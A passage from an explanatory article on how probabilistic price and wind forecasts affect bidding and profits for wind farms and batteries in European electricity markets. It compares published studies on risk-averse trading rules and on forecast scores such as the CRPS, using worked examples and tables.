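| Nothing day-ahead | $7,035 | $0.03 | $5,578 | −$0.62 |
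| Highest expected profit | $7,562 | −$8.57 | $6,304 | −$7.88 |
| CVaR with weight 0.1 | $7,505 | −$7.53 | $6,443 | −$4.65 |
| CVaR with weight 0.3 | $7,470 | −$3.30 | $6,417 | −$2.22 |

Without the charge, the operator with a weight of 0.3 earned 1.2% less than the risk-neutral operator, but its average loss in the worst hours was more than 60% smaller. It still earned 4.5% more than it would have by bidding the point forecast.

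With the charge, both cautious operators earned more than the risk-neutral one. Botterud and colleagues suspect that poor price forecasts were the cause, since a farm that bets on a spread that doesn't appear still pays the charge. Caution kept the bids closer to the expected output, which limited the damage. Bidding the plain point forecast earned the most. The test covered one month and paired wind from 2006 with prices from 2009, so it can't show how windy hours affect prices. Sumaili, Bessa and colleagues (2012), in *Wind Power Trading under Uncertainty in LMP Markets*, applied the model to a real American wind farm and again found that price expectations largely drove the bids when there was no charge.

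In a simulation of Belgian intraday trading in *Optimal Intraday Power Trading for Single-Price Balancing Markets* (2024), a risk-averse strategy that adapted its settings over time also made more profit with fewer trades.

### When refusing to sell raises income

In *Arbitrage in short-term electricity markets*, Maciejowska and Nitka (2026) simulated a small German company with wind and solar plants that splits its forecast output between the day-ahead and intraday markets. To get joint scenarios of output and both prices, they randomly divided a year of past data, fitted simple models to one part, and collected the models' errors on the other. They kept errors from the same hour together to preserve the links between output and prices, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

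For each possible split, the scenarios gave a distribution of profit. One rule was to choose the split with the highest median profit, and another was to choose the split with the highest average profit in the worst 10% of scenarios (the CVaR). The table shows profits as a percentage of what the company would have made by selling its whole forecast day-ahead.

| Rule | Profit, 2019–2021 | Worst 10% of hours | Profit, 2021–2023 | Worst 10% of hours |
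|---|---|---|---|---|
| All day-ahead | 100 | −81 | 100 | 4.9 |
| All intraday | 103.0 | −103 | 98.9 | −0.7 |
| Highest median profit | 104.1 | −86 | 104.3 | 6.5 |
| Highest CVaR | 102.1 | −78 | 102.8 | 6.6 |

The median rule nearly always put everything in one market, while the CVaR rule split the output in over 70% of hours. In the first period, the CVaR rule modestly improved results in the bad hours but gave up about half of the gain. In the second, it reduced profit by 1.4% with almost no improvement in the bad hours. A good forecast of the average spread could also have shown which market to prefer, so the 4% doesn't measure the value of a distribution.

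The company earned more by sometimes not producing. Maciejowska and Nitka let it shut down in any hour when a chosen quantile of its forecast profit was negative. In the first period, the best choice was about the 30% quantile. The company then stayed out of the market in 5% to 6% of hours. It earned up to 10% more than by selling everything day-ahead, and about 6% more than with the same strategy and no shutdowns.

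A cautious rule can raise average income. For example, suppose producing costs €10/MWh. The company has a 65% chance of producing 40 MWh and selling at €25/MWh, for a profit of €600. It has a 35% chance that it will be very windy everywhere, so that it produces 80 MWh, sells at −€10/MWh and loses €1,600. Producing loses €170 on average, because the company produces most when the price is lowest. A company that looked only at the median profit (€600), or at average output times average margin (about €150), would still produce. A cautious company that looks at the 30% quantile of profit, which is a loss of €1,600, shuts down and saves €170 on average.

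The rule can also go wrong because it checks only the sign of the quantile. If the better price were €100, the 30% quantile would still be a loss of €1,600, but the average profit would be €1,780, and the company would give up that profit by shutting down. This fits the second period, when prices were much higher. The best quantile was then about 70%, the company almost never shut down, and it earned less with the most cautious rules than by selling everything day-ahead. A risk-neutral company should instead use the average of the profit distribution, which gives the right answer in both examples.

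The gain of up to 10% also depends on the type of order. The simulated company sold at any price. As with the gas plant, a limit order at €10 would have kept it from selling day-ahead below its cost, even without a forecast, so part of the gain probably arose because the company set no price limit. According to *Risk aware battery arbitrage* (2026), Janczura and Wójcik also found that risk measures such as VaR and CVaR improved short-term trading in Germany and Poland.

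### Rare losses are the hardest to check

A risk-averse bidder relies on the lower tail of the profit forecast, which has the least evidence behind it. Suppose a forecaster states a 1% quantile of profit for the same hour every day. Profit should fall below it three or four times a year, but will do so about seven times if the true chance is 2%. A test that rejects the forecast after eight or more such days in a year will rarely reject a good forecast, but it will miss this error more than half the time, even though the forecast understates the chance of a large loss by half. CVaR is harder to check because it also depends on how large the losses are, and a year provides only a handful of them to average.

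Probabilistic forecasts tend to understate the risk of extreme prices. Every method that Maciejowska and Nitka tested for prices gave ranges that were mostly too narrow. With their own method, the day-ahead price fell outside the 98% range in 2.6% of hours in the first period and 3.9% in the second, when gas prices had soared. A bidder who relied on those ranges in 2022 would have met extreme prices about twice as often as it expected.

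### One plant's risk and its owner's

The owner of several plants may not need to protect each one against losses. Suppose the owner of the farm in the ten scenarios also has 60 MWh of idle gas capacity that costs €50/MWh to run and can start in time to help a short system. In each shortage, the gas plant earns €30 per MWh, or €1,800. With a weight between 1/6 and 1 on the CVaR of the farm and gas plant's combined income, the owner should sell 75 MWh of wind power instead of 39, because the gas plant makes money exactly when the farm loses it. Limiting the farm's risk separately would sacrifice profit to prevent a loss that the company as a whole doesn't suffer.

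Other owners pass the risk on. *Balancing Generation from Renewable Energy Sources* (2023) describes a Polish trading company that pays a pool of wind farms the day-ahead price minus a commission and takes on the market risk. Botterud and colleagues note that most wind farms in the United States sold their power under long-term contracts.

Risk also averages out over time. In the earlier single-price example with a 30% chance of a shortage, a farm that sells 100 MWh instead of 50 gains €1,000 if there is no shortage and loses €1,500 if there is one. Over a thousand such hours, if they are unrelated, it gains about €250,000, give or take €36,000, and has practically no chance of losing overall. An owner who judges results by the year can therefore accept hourly losses that would alarm a trader with a daily loss limit. But if the true chance of a shortage is 45%, the farm loses about €125,000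 over the same hours, and the expected loss grows the longer it trades.

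## What do battery trading studies show?

A battery owner may need more than a forecast of the average price, both to set price limits and to avoid losses. Batteries are also easy to simulate because the price is the only unknown, so researchers who forecast day-ahead prices often use a simulated battery to test whether a better forecast earns more money.

Most tests of probabilistic forecasts use the strategy mentioned earlier, in which the owner uses quantile forecasts to set the price limits for both orders. Hirsch and Ziel list seven studies that use it and three that use a variant.

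### One day of trading

Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, describes the version that most of the others follow. His battery holds 2.5 MWh and must keep at least 0.5 MWh. It charges or discharges 1 MWh at a time and loses 10% each way, so the owner has to buy 1.11 MWh to store 1 MWh, and can then sell only 0.9 MWh. Each day should start with 1 MWh ready to sell and room for one more. Before the auction the owner takes three steps:

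1. Pick the hours with the lowest and the highest median price forecast.
2. Choose the width of a prediction interval. The 80% interval, for example, runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.
3. Offer to buy in the cheap hour at any price up to the top of its interval, and to sell in the expensive hour at any price down to the bottom of its interval.

Suppose the median price forecast is €40 at 04:00 and €100 at 19:00. The 90% quantile at 04:00 is €55 and the 10% quantile at 19:00 is €80. The battery owner offers to buy at up to €55 and sell at €80 or more. A trader with only a point forecast would place the same two orders without price limits. The table shows what each earns on the day.

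| Price at 04:00 | Price at 19:00 | Orders that clear | Cash with limits | Cash without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €45 | €95 | Both | €35.50 | €35.50 |
| €45 | €75 | Purchase only | −€50.00 | €17.50 |
| €60 | €95 | Sale only | €85.50 | €18.83 |
| €60 | €75 | Neither | €0 | €0.83 |

In the second row the battery ends the day full, so the next day the owner has to sell 0.9 MWh at whatever price the auction sets before buying again. At €90 per MWh, the sale brings in €81, and the purchase and sale together earn €31, which is €13.50 more than the trader without limits made. At €60, they earn €4, which is €13.50 less than that trader made. In the third row the battery ends the day empty, and the owner has to buy 1.11 MWh the next day at whatever price the auction sets.

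The limit is therefore a bet that an unusually bad price today will be better tomorrow, but quantile forecasts for today's hours contain no information about whether it will be.

### Gains in Poland, Germany and Spain

The largest gains come from Poland. *Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies* (Uniejewski, 2023) reprints a 2021 paper in which Uniejewski and Rafał Weron tested an earlier version of the strategy on the Polish exchange, from September 2017 to the end of 2019. Their battery bought 1 MWh and sold 0.8 MWh. If only one order cleared, the owner made the other trade in the same hour at the balancing-market price. Bidding from quantiles earned 5% to 19% more than bidding from point forecasts.

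Some of that gain may come from the balancing market. A price limit moves a purchase there when the day-ahead price is unexpectedly high, which saves money if balancing prices are usually lower than the day-ahead price on those occasions. A trader could get much of the same saving from a point forecast by bidding, say, the forecast plus a fixed margin.

Uniejewski's later version leaves out the balancing market, and the gain is smaller. He tested nine forecasting methods on German and Spanish prices from June 2017 to the end of 2023, with intervals from 70% to 98%. The best result, from the Spanish market with the 94% interval and the best of the nine methods, was 3.5% higher than with unlimited orders based on a point forecast. A trader would have had to choose the interval and the method in advance.

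With a 94% interval, each order should fail on only about 3% of days, so a few extreme days could account for the whole gain. The best profits in the study were a little over €43 per cycle of charging and discharging, so a 3.5% gain is about €1.50 per cycle. If one purchase in a hundred avoided a price €135 above the next day's, that would be enough to produce the gain. Part of the gain may also come from the choice of hours, because the quantile strategy picks them from its median forecast and the benchmark picks them from the point forecast.

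The 3.5% gain is also in profit per MWh traded, which can rise while total profit falls. Suppose orders without limits trade 100 MWh at a profit of €20 per MWh before fees and battery wear, or €2,000 in total. Limits that reject the least profitable trades might leave 90 MWh at €21 per MWh, which is 5% more per MWh but only €1,890 in total. The owner would then be better off with limits only if fees and battery wear cost more than €11 per MWh traded.

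Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, found that with limits set from a 50% interval, the battery traded between 88% and 98% as much as with unlimited orders, depending on the market and the method. With an 80% interval it traded at least 97% as much, and with a 98% interval practically the same. Volume falls only when both orders fail, because the owner makes up for a single failure the next day. At wide intervals, it therefore matters little whether profit is measured per MWh or in total, but with a 50% interval, profit per MWh can hide a fall in total profit. The researchers also point out that fewer cycles mean less wear, but they did not put a price on it.

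The profit comparison gave mixed results. In Germany, bids based on probabilistic forecasts generally earned more than unlimited orders, but no method was consistently the most profitable. Adding past forecast errors to the point forecast was among the best methods until 2022 and among the worst in 2023. Another method earned the most when prices were volatile in 2021 and 2022, and the least in calmer years. A trader who chose a method at the start of 2023 based on its past profits could easily have chosen a poor one.

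In Poland, only four of the eight methods earned more per MWh than unlimited orders. The test period mostly overlapped with that of the 2021 paper, which found the gains of 5% to 19%. Some of the forecasting methods were different, but so was the treatment of failed orders, which this time went into the next day's auction. The difference in results makes it more likely that the balancing market contributed to the earlier gains.

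### Why a worse forecast can earn more

These studies rank forecasts by profit, so a forecast that states uncertainty correctly should earn the most. Hirsch and Ziel show that with quantile limit orders it may not. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the buy and sell orders execute together or not at all. The average profit is then the chance that both clear, multiplied by the average profit when they do. A forecast that overstates uncertainty has wider intervals, which lead to looser limits. More trades then clear, but the extra ones are less profitable on average, so the overall average profit can rise or fall.

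The table gives the average profit per MWh for a battery without losses when the two prices are independent and normally distributed. The owner sets the limits from the 50% interval, so each should reject one price in four. The three forecasts have the correct means and differ only in their standard deviations.

| Mean prices | True standard deviation | Forecast states half | Forecast states the truth | Forecast states double | No limits |
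|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 and €100 | €10 | €24.70 | €32.90 | €44.50 | €50.00 |
| €90 and €100 | €20 | €13.50 | €15.20 | €14.20 | €10.00 |

In the first row the trade almost never loses money, so rejecting an order usually means losing a profit. The forecaster who doubles the reported uncertainty earns 35% more than the honest one, and the trader who ignores the quantiles and sets no limits earns the most. In the second row many trades would lose money, so rejecting some of them helps, and the honest forecast does best of the three. A researcher can't tell from profits alone whether a method earned more because it forecast prices better or because its intervals happened to be too wide.

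The second row is also calculated as if the prices at the two hours were unrelated. If they always rose and fell together, both orders would clear only half the time and earn €10 when they did, for an average of €5, half of what the trader without limits earns. Electricity prices are positively correlated across the day, and when Hirsch and Ziel ran the strategy on German prices, the orders cleared less often than they would have if prices in different hours were independent.

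The battery's margin also varies less when prices in the buying and selling hours are positively correlated. If each price has a standard deviation of €20, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about €28 when the prices are independent and about €13 when their correlation is 0.8. Separate quantiles for each hour don't reflect this. Neither does the variant strategy, in which the owner picks the hours by comparing a low quantile of the selling price with a high quantile of the buying price and then trades without price limits.

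### A battery that can stay idle

Hirsch and Ziel suggest dropping the price limits and using price scenarios for the whole day. The owner calculates the profit from every pair of hours in each scenario, picks the pair with the best average profit or the best CVaR (the average of the worst cases), and trades at any price. An owner who picks by average profit gains nothing from the scenarios, because with fixed volumes the average profit depends only on the mean price of each hour.

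Weron and Maciejowska (2026) test this well in *From electricity prices to profits*, which simulates a 1 MWh battery in Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024. (This is Tomasz Weron, not the Rafał Weron of the Polish study.) Each day, the battery could charge in one hour and discharge in another, with no limits on the orders, or stay idle. In one version, trading cost nothing beyond the energy losses. In the other, each cycle cost €40, roughly the average grid fee per MWh for energy-intensive German companies in 2024.

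The point forecast came from a simple regression on recent prices, expected demand, expected wind and solar output, and fuel prices. One trader followed this forecast every day, and another stayed idle whenever the forecast predicted a loss. The traders with probabilistic forecasts chose the pair of hours with the highest median profit across the scenarios and stayed idle if the chance of a loss reached a set threshold.

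The table shows profits as a share of what the owner would have made with perfect foresight. The fourth row uses the same point forecast as the two rows above it and builds scenarios by adding that forecast's errors from the past year to it. The last row shows the method that Weron and Maciejowska recommend. This method repeatedly splits the past year at random, fits the model on one part and collects its errors on the other. It then averages the results over four lengths of data.

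| Strategy | Germany, no cost | Germany, €40 | Spain, no cost | Spain, €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge at 04:00 and discharge at 20:00 every day | 49.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | −150.2% |
| Point forecast, trade every day | 90.4% | 80.4% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
| Point forecast, idle if it predicts a loss | 90.4% | 83.0% | 87.6% | 61.4% |
| Same point forecast with its past errors | 90.0% | 83.8% | 86.6% | 64.1% |
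| Recommended probabilistic method | 90.9% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 67.0% |

Without costs, the point forecast did about as well as the best distributions. The trader in the fourth row did worse than the point-forecast trader by 0.3 points in Germany and 0.9 points in Spain. The two sets of forecasts have the same mean, and both traders traded nearly every day, so the difference comes almost entirely from choosing the hours by median instead of mean profit. The mean is the right choice for an owner who cares about average profit.

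With a cost of €40, the recommended method earned a larger share of the perfect-foresight profit than the better point-forecast trader, by 2.5 percentage points in Germany and 5.5 in Spain. Over three years, it earned roughly €1,600 more per MWh of battery than that trader in Germany (about 3%) and €1,400 more in Spain (about 9%). Weron and Maciejowska describe the profits as 2.5% to 5.5% higher, but those figures are the differences in percentage points.

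With no cost, the best trade made money on more than 99% of days, so the owner only had to choose the hours, and a ranking of average prices is enough for that. With the €40 cost, the best possible trade would have lost money on 20% of days in Germany and 43% in Spain, so it was better to stay idle on those days. The owner therefore has to judge whether the day's price difference will cover the cost, and near the break-even point small errors turn a profit into a loss.

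A trader can make most of that judgement with a point forecast alone. In Spain, the point-forecast trader gained 21 points by staying idle when the forecast showed a loss, and the recommended method added another 5.5 points. In Germany, the two gains were about equal.

At a cost of €40, the best thresholds were mostly 30% or 40%, which means that owners earned more by refusing some trades that were more likely than not to make money. In theory, the distribution shouldn't have added anything. Owners decide at noon, before the prices are set, and those who want the highest average profit should trade whenever the average profit is positive, which again requires only the mean.

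A likely explanation is that the forecast overestimates the profit from the hours the owner selects. Suppose the prices at 19:00 and 20:00 both have a true mean of €90, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be €5 too high or €5 too low. The owner sells in the hour with the higher forecast. Three times out of four at least one forecast is too high, so the forecast for the chosen hour averages €92.50, while the battery still earns €90 on average. Similarly, when the owner buys in the hour with the lowest forecast, that forecast tends to be too low. If it is also off by €2.50 on average, a forecast profit of €3 corresponds to an average loss of €2.

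A threshold of 30% corrects for this by requiring a safety margin, which is wider on days when prices are more uncertain. A point-forecast trader could also require a margin, for instance by trading only when the forecast profit is at least €8. Weron and Maciejowska didn't test such a trader, so their study can't show how much of the gain depends on having a probabilistic forecast.

### How much of that gain is due to the distribution

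The fourth row of the table is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same point forecast as the point-forecast trader. Adding that forecast's past errors raised profits by 0.7 points in Germany and 2.6 points in Spain. The rest of the recommended method's lead comes from fitting the model differently, including averaging over four lengths of data. This also improves the central forecast, so a point forecast averaged in the same way might have captured part of the remaining lead.

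Even these figures are biased in favour of the probabilistic traders, because Weron and Maciejowska tried thresholds from 10% to 90% and reported the one with the highest profit over the three test years. The point-forecast trader had no threshold to tune. A real battery owner would have to choose the threshold from earlier data, and a slightly wrong choice could erase the 0.7-point lead in Germany.

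Despite this advantage, four of the seven probabilistic methods in Germany and one in Spain earned less than the point-forecast trader who stayed idle when the forecast showed a loss. Two of the four in Germany treated the hours as independent. The prices at which a battery buys and sells tend to move together, so these methods overstated the risk of a trade. Their 95% intervals for the battery's profit contained the actual profit 96% to 98% of the time, even though their intervals for single prices were slightly too narrow. The other two modeled the dependence between hours but fitted their regressions on half a year of data or less, so less accurate central forecasts may explain their results.

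The probabilistic method reduced losses more than it increased profit. On the worst 5% of trading days in Germany, the point-forecast trader who could stay idle lost more than €21.77, while the trader using the recommended probabilistic method lost more than €13.82. In Spain, the figures were €27.88 and €21.42. The probabilistic trader avoided many losing days by trading less often, on 81% of days instead of 92% in Germany and on 63% instead of 75% in Spain.

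### Planning for the worst days

An owner who wants to avoid large losses has a reason to use the whole forecast distribution even without trading costs. Hirsch and Ziel tested this on German day-ahead prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. Their battery held 10 MWh and took one, two or four hours to charge, with one or two cycles a day. The owner maximised either the average profit over all cases or the average over the worst half, quarter or tenth of cases (the CVaR).

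The study compared seven forecasting models. The simplest drew random days from the past. The most detailed model forecast the centre and width of each hour's price distribution and allowed for extreme prices. Three of the seven were versions of this model that gave the same distribution as each other for each hour and differed only in how prices in different hours moved together. One assumed the hours were independent, one used a single set of correlations, and one used a separate set for each weekday.

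When the owner maximised average profit, the detailed model earned the most. When the owner maximised the CVaR of the worst quarter or worst tenth of outcomes, a simpler regression model that resampled its past errors earned the most. Both models understated the risk, but the simpler one did so much more. The owner's result should have fallen below the forecast 10% quantile on 10% of days. It did so on about 32% of days with the simpler model, compared with 22% to 25% when the detailed model treated the hours as independent and 16% to 19% when it included correlations between them.

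A forecast that understates risk can lead to higher profit in such a test. Suppose a trade earns €60 nine times out of ten and loses €100 the other time, so it earns €44 on average. An owner who maximises the average of the worst tenth of cases should refuse it, because that average is a loss of €100. If the forecast misses the possible loss, the owner takes the trade and earns more on average, but runs the risk they wanted to avoid. Hirsch and Ziel conclude that total profit is unsuitable for comparing forecasts for a cautious owner.

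The random past days, by contrast, made the owner very cautious. Profits were low but varied little, and the ratio of average daily profit to its standard deviation (the Sharpe ratio) was surprisingly high. The same model could therefore rank near the bottom by average profit and near the top by Sharpe ratio.

The correlations between hours mattered more when the owner was more cautious or the battery took longer to charge, and less when the owner could split the volume into many small trades. Most earlier studies allow only one purchase and one sale a day. When Hirsch and Ziel allowed up to 24 orders, cautious owners earned more, especially with the models that ignored the correlations or drew random past days. This is because spreading the volume over several hours reduces risk even if the forecast misses how the hours move together. An owner who maximised average profit with a one-hour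 battery earned exactly the same under both limits.

These tests rank distributions against each other, but not against a cautious owner's rule of thumb based only on a point forecast, such as trading half the volume on volatile days. They show that a cautious owner needs a distribution with realistic tails and correlations, but not how much money such a distribution is worth.

### What survives of the gains

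Much of the advantage of probabilistic forecasts in these studies depends on which orders the simulated owner could place. The German owner with a cost of €40 could use a loop order with a minimum cash flow of €40. The battery would then trade on exactly the days when the chosen hours cover the cost. For the same pair of hours, no rule that decides at noon can earn more on any day, whatever the forecast. The order would also eliminate the kind of loss that the probabilistic trader reduced from €21.77 to €13.82.

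The distribution could still help this owner choose the hours, because a loop order can change which pair is best. None of the battery studies here measured how much this would add to profit. A simple test would compare the total profits, over the same days, of two traders using the same loop order, one with a point forecast and the other with scenarios.

So far, the easiest gain to defend comes from adding past errors to an unchanged point forecast. This raised profit, measured as a share of perfect-foresight profit, by 0.7 percentage points in Germany and 2.6 in Spain. The gain applies to an owner who pays about €40 per cycle, can't make the trade conditional on the price, and picks a good threshold. An owner who pays nothing per cycle and cares only about average profit has no reason to expect any gain from a forecast distribution in the day-ahead auction. The Polish gains of 5% to 19%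 may be real for a battery that can also trade in the balancing market, but they can't be attributed to the forecast alone.

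## Does a more accurate forecast distribution earn more money?

More accurate forecast distributions usually earn more money, but a forecast can improve on every standard score without changing any bid. A forecast's value to a bidder depends on its accuracy, but also on what else the bidder knows and which part of the distribution the bid uses.

If a wind farm's output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 MWh, and it loses €15 per missing MWh and €5 per surplus MWh, selling the mean of 50 MWh costs it an average of €250 an hour in imbalances. Selling the 25% quantile, 25 MWh, costs an average of €187.50.

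Suppose the forecaster wrongly believes that output will be between 40 and 60 MWh. The 25% quantile of that forecast is 45 MWh, and selling 45 MWh costs €227.50. The forecast is very poor, since output falls outside its range four times out of five, but it still saves €22.50 compared with selling the mean because it moves the bid in the right direction.

Getting the penalties wrong costs far more. An operator who has the perfect distribution but swaps the two penalties sells the 75% quantile, 75 MWh, and pays €437.50. Ignoring the distribution and selling the mean would have cost €187.50 less.

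For this farm, any bid between 0 and 50 MWh costs less than bidding the mean. The operator therefore gains from the distribution as long as it knows that shortages cost it more than surpluses, even if it is badly wrong about how much more. If it is unsure which costs more, a better wind forecast can't protect it. The Danish portfolio with unlimited quantile bids did worse for this reason in the few periods when its penalty forecasts were wrong.

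*On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation*, by Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis, examines how forecast quality relates to value and finds a clear benefit from using probabilistic wind forecasts to bid in a European market. Like the farm's €62.50, that benefit comes from the forecast and the penalties together.

### What a general score rewards

The CRPS, which averages the pinball score over all quantiles, can rank forecasts differently from the farm's costs. The table compares four forecasts for the same farm. The last column gives the average cost for a different bidder. Its two losses also add up to €20, but they vary so much from hour to hour that it needs every quantile equally often.

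| Forecast | CRPS | Bid with losses of €5 and €15 | Cost of that bid | Average cost if every quantile is needed equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 MWh (correct) | 16.7 MWh | 25 MWh | €187.50 | €166.70 |
| 40 to 60 MWh | 22.0 MWh | 45 MWh | €227.50 | €220.00 |
| 50 MWh exactly | 25.0 MWh | 50 MWh | €250.00 | €250.00 |
| 20 to 40 MWh | 26.0 MWh | 25 MWh | €187.50 | €260.00 |

The forecast of 20 to 40 MWh has the worst score of the four, worse even than the single-number forecast. But its 25% quantile happens to be correct, so it serves the first farm as well as the true distribution would. It costs the second bidder more than any of the other three.

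The last column is always €10 times the CRPS, so the CRPS measures the average cost to a bidder who might need any quantile. For a bidder who always needs the same quantile, the pinball score for that quantile is a better measure. Most real bidders fall between these two cases.

### A test with twelve combined forecasts

Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, asked whether minimising the CRPS leads to the most profitable bids. They began with twelve existing forecasts of German day-ahead prices, each giving 99 quantiles for every hour. Eight came from neural networks that predict the parameters of a distribution. Four of these networks used a normal distribution, and four used a more flexible one that can be skewed. The other four forecasts were made by converting the point forecasts of a regression model or a neural network into quantiles.

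Nitka and Weron then averaged these forecasts in groups, quantile by quantile. Each group contained the four networks that used the same curve, either alone or with two of the other forecasts. They averaged each group twice, once with equal weights and once with CRPS learning, which gives more weight to forecasts that have done well so far and sets the weights separately for each quantile. This produced twelve combined forecasts.

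A simulated battery like Uniejewski's used each of them with the quantile limit orders from the previous section. The test ran for 554 days, from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2020. The table shows the six combinations that used the flexible curve, ordered by average pinball score, which is half the CRPS.

| Networks combined with | Weights | Average pinball score | Profit, 50% interval | Profit, 70% interval | Profit, 90% interval |
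|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression-based quantiles | CRPS learning | 1.259 | €11,924 | €11,995 | €10,911 |
| Regression-based quantiles | Equal | 1.269 | €12,210 | €12,115 | €10,409 |
| Network-based quantiles | Equal | 1.280 | €11,601 | €11,994 | €10,374 |
| Network-based quantiles | CRPS learning | 1.283 | €11,514 | €11,978 | €10,868 |
| Nothing | CRPS learning | 1.294 | €11,806 | €12,033 | €10,500 |
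| Nothing | Equal | 1.299 | €12,122 | €12,106 | €10,189 |

The forecast in the top row was significantly more accurate than all the others, but it earned the most only with the 90% interval. The least accurate of the six earned the second most with the 50%, 60% and 70% intervals. The highest profit in the study was €12,225, from equal weights and a 60% interval. The CRPS-weighted version earned €87 less over the 554 days, or about 16 cents a day.

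Nitka and Weron conclude that CRPS learning's better accuracy did not bring higher profits, but the result depends on the interval. Equal weights earned more than CRPS learning in all six groups with the 50% interval and in five with the 60% interval. With the 70% interval, each earned more in three groups, and with the 80% and 90% intervals, CRPS learning earned more in all six.

Their explanation is that CRPS learning did worse on the lowest few percentiles. That can't be the direct cause, since even the widest interval only runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile. The width of the distributions is a more likely cause. In the example they plot, CRPS learning produces the narrower distribution. A narrow distribution makes the limits of a 50% interval tight, so the exchange rejects more orders. With a 90% interval, the exchange rarely rejects orders, but the strategy also checks the worst-case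 profit before trading, and a narrow distribution passes that check more often.

The published profits fit this account. Dividing total profit by profit per trade gives the approximate number of trades for the two most accurate forecasts. With the 50% interval, there were about 1,040 trades for equal weights and 1,020 for CRPS learning. With the 90% interval, there were about 740 and 810. The ranking of the weights may therefore reflect the trading rule more than the forecasts, as Hirsch and Ziel warned about quantile orders in general.

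Larger differences in accuracy did come with higher earnings. The combinations that used the flexible curve scored 3.4% lower (better) on average than those that used the normal curve. They earned 2.3% more on average with the 60% interval and 27% more with the 90% interval.

In their summary, Nitka and Weron put the best forecast at 96% of the maximum profit, on a scale that starts at the worst possible result, a loss of €21,425. This makes the profits look closer to perfect than they were. Buying at 03:00 and selling at 19:00 every day reaches 84% on the same scale. As shares of the €13,587 that perfect foresight would have earned, the two results are 90% and 59%. Nitka and Weron compared distributions only with each other and did not include a trader with a good point forecast, so we can't tell from their test what a distribution adds.

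### Accurate prices, wrong hours

A more accurate point forecast can also lead to lower profit. Suppose the price will be €95 at 19:00 and €100 at 20:00. One forecast is €20 too high in both hours, but a battery owner who uses it still sells at 20:00 and gets the best price. Another predicts €98 and €97. It is off by only €3 in each hour, but a battery owner who uses it sells at 19:00 and gets €5 less.

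Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, measured how often this matters. They made 192 point forecasts of German day-ahead prices for 2020 to 2024 by varying the model type, settings and length of the data. They then used each forecast to choose trading hours for two simulated 3 MWh batteries, one that could charge fully in an hour and one that needed three.

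The choice of forecast affected profit. In 2022 the faster battery earned €134.05 per MWh with the most profitable forecast and €115.52 with the least profitable. But the usual accuracy measures were poor predictors of which forecasts would earn more. The table shows how strongly each measure's ranking of the forecasts agreed with their ranking by profit, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The figures are averages over one-year windows.

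| Measure of the forecast | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| How much the errors vary within a day | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Whether the forecast ranks the day's hours correctly | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| How many hours it misses the daily low and high by | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| How many euros those misses cost | 0.96 | 0.90 |

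The last measure is almost the same as the profit lost by choosing the wrong hours, so its close agreement with profit is nearly guaranteed. The fourth measure is more informative because a forecaster can calculate it without knowing anything about the battery.

Accuracy still matters despite these weak correlations. A forecast that drew prices at random would do badly on both accuracy and profit. But all 192 forecasts came from sensible models with similar inputs, and among forecasts of similar quality, small differences in average error are a poor guide to which one picks the better hours.

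A measure that tracks profit well can also stop doing so. For the faster battery, the agreement between profit and the hours missed fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year, towards the end of 2024. By then, solar power had created a second cheap period around midday. A forecast could then put the cheapest hour at 13:00 when it was 03:00, a ten-hour error, and the battery would lose almost no money.

### How much of the forecast the bid uses

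The error measures count all 24 hours equally, but a battery that trades once a day uses only two of them. Hirsch and Ziel prove that a battery's profit can't identify the correct forecast distribution, because different distributions can lead to the same bid.

Forecast errors that don't affect one battery's revenue can reduce the revenue of a slightly different battery. Suppose the mean prices at 18:00, 19:00 and 20:00 are €80, €100 and €95, and a forecast puts them at €95, €100 and €70. A one-hour battery still sells at 19:00, so it loses nothing by using the forecast. A battery that needs two hours to discharge sells at 18:00 and 19:00 instead of 19:00 and 20:00, and earns €15 less for every MW it can deliver. An owner who chose this forecast for its record with the one-hour battery would have had no warning of this loss.

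The reverse happens too, since a standard score can miss something that the bid needs. The three versions of Hirsch and Ziel's detailed model had the same CRPS, €10.77/MWh, because they differed only in how prices in different hours moved together. The variogram score, which is based on differences between hours, was about a fifth lower (better) for the two versions that allowed for correlation. A cautious owner who looked only at the CRPS would have had no reason to prefer them.

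Profits should therefore follow the scores more closely when the bid uses more of the forecast, and the evidence mostly supports this. In the table above, the three-hour battery's profits are more closely related to the ordinary error measures than the one-hour battery's. Hirsch and colleagues found that better forecasts went with higher profits in German intraday trading, where a battery trades many delivery hours at once and keeps revising its position. The link was stronger for the more aggressive strategies. Teams with lower pinball scores also earned more in the British trading competition, although the bids there used only the centre of the distribution.

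Forecasters can also score forecasts of the quantity the bidder cares about. Weron and Maciejowska forecast the distribution of the battery's profit for every possible pair of charging and discharging hours, then calculated the CRPS of those forecasts. Some methods that were well calibrated for each hour did poorly on this test because they missed how prices in different hours move together. The methods that resampled whole days of past errors did best in both Germany and Spain. This score is still fairly general because it covers every possible trade, not only the one the bidder chose.

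Hirsch and Ziel suggest that a cautious owner also have every model forecast the results of the bids that each model recommends. If other models forecast the results of one model's bids significantly better than that model does, the owner should not trust those bids. In their test, the simple regression model that had earned the most for the most cautious owners did badly on this check, because the detailed models forecast the results of its bids better than it did.

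### Training a model to produce the bid

If only the bid matters, a forecaster can train a model to choose it directly, without forecasting a distribution. Suppose a wind farm's records contain four hours with weather like tomorrow's, in which it produced 10, 40, 60 and 90 MWh. If it loses €15 per MWh of shortfall and €5 per MWh of surplus, selling the mean of 50 MWh in each hour would have cost €1,000 in total. Selling 30 MWh would have cost €800, and no other fixed volume would have cost less, so the farm can sell 30 MWh tomorrow without estimating any probabilities.

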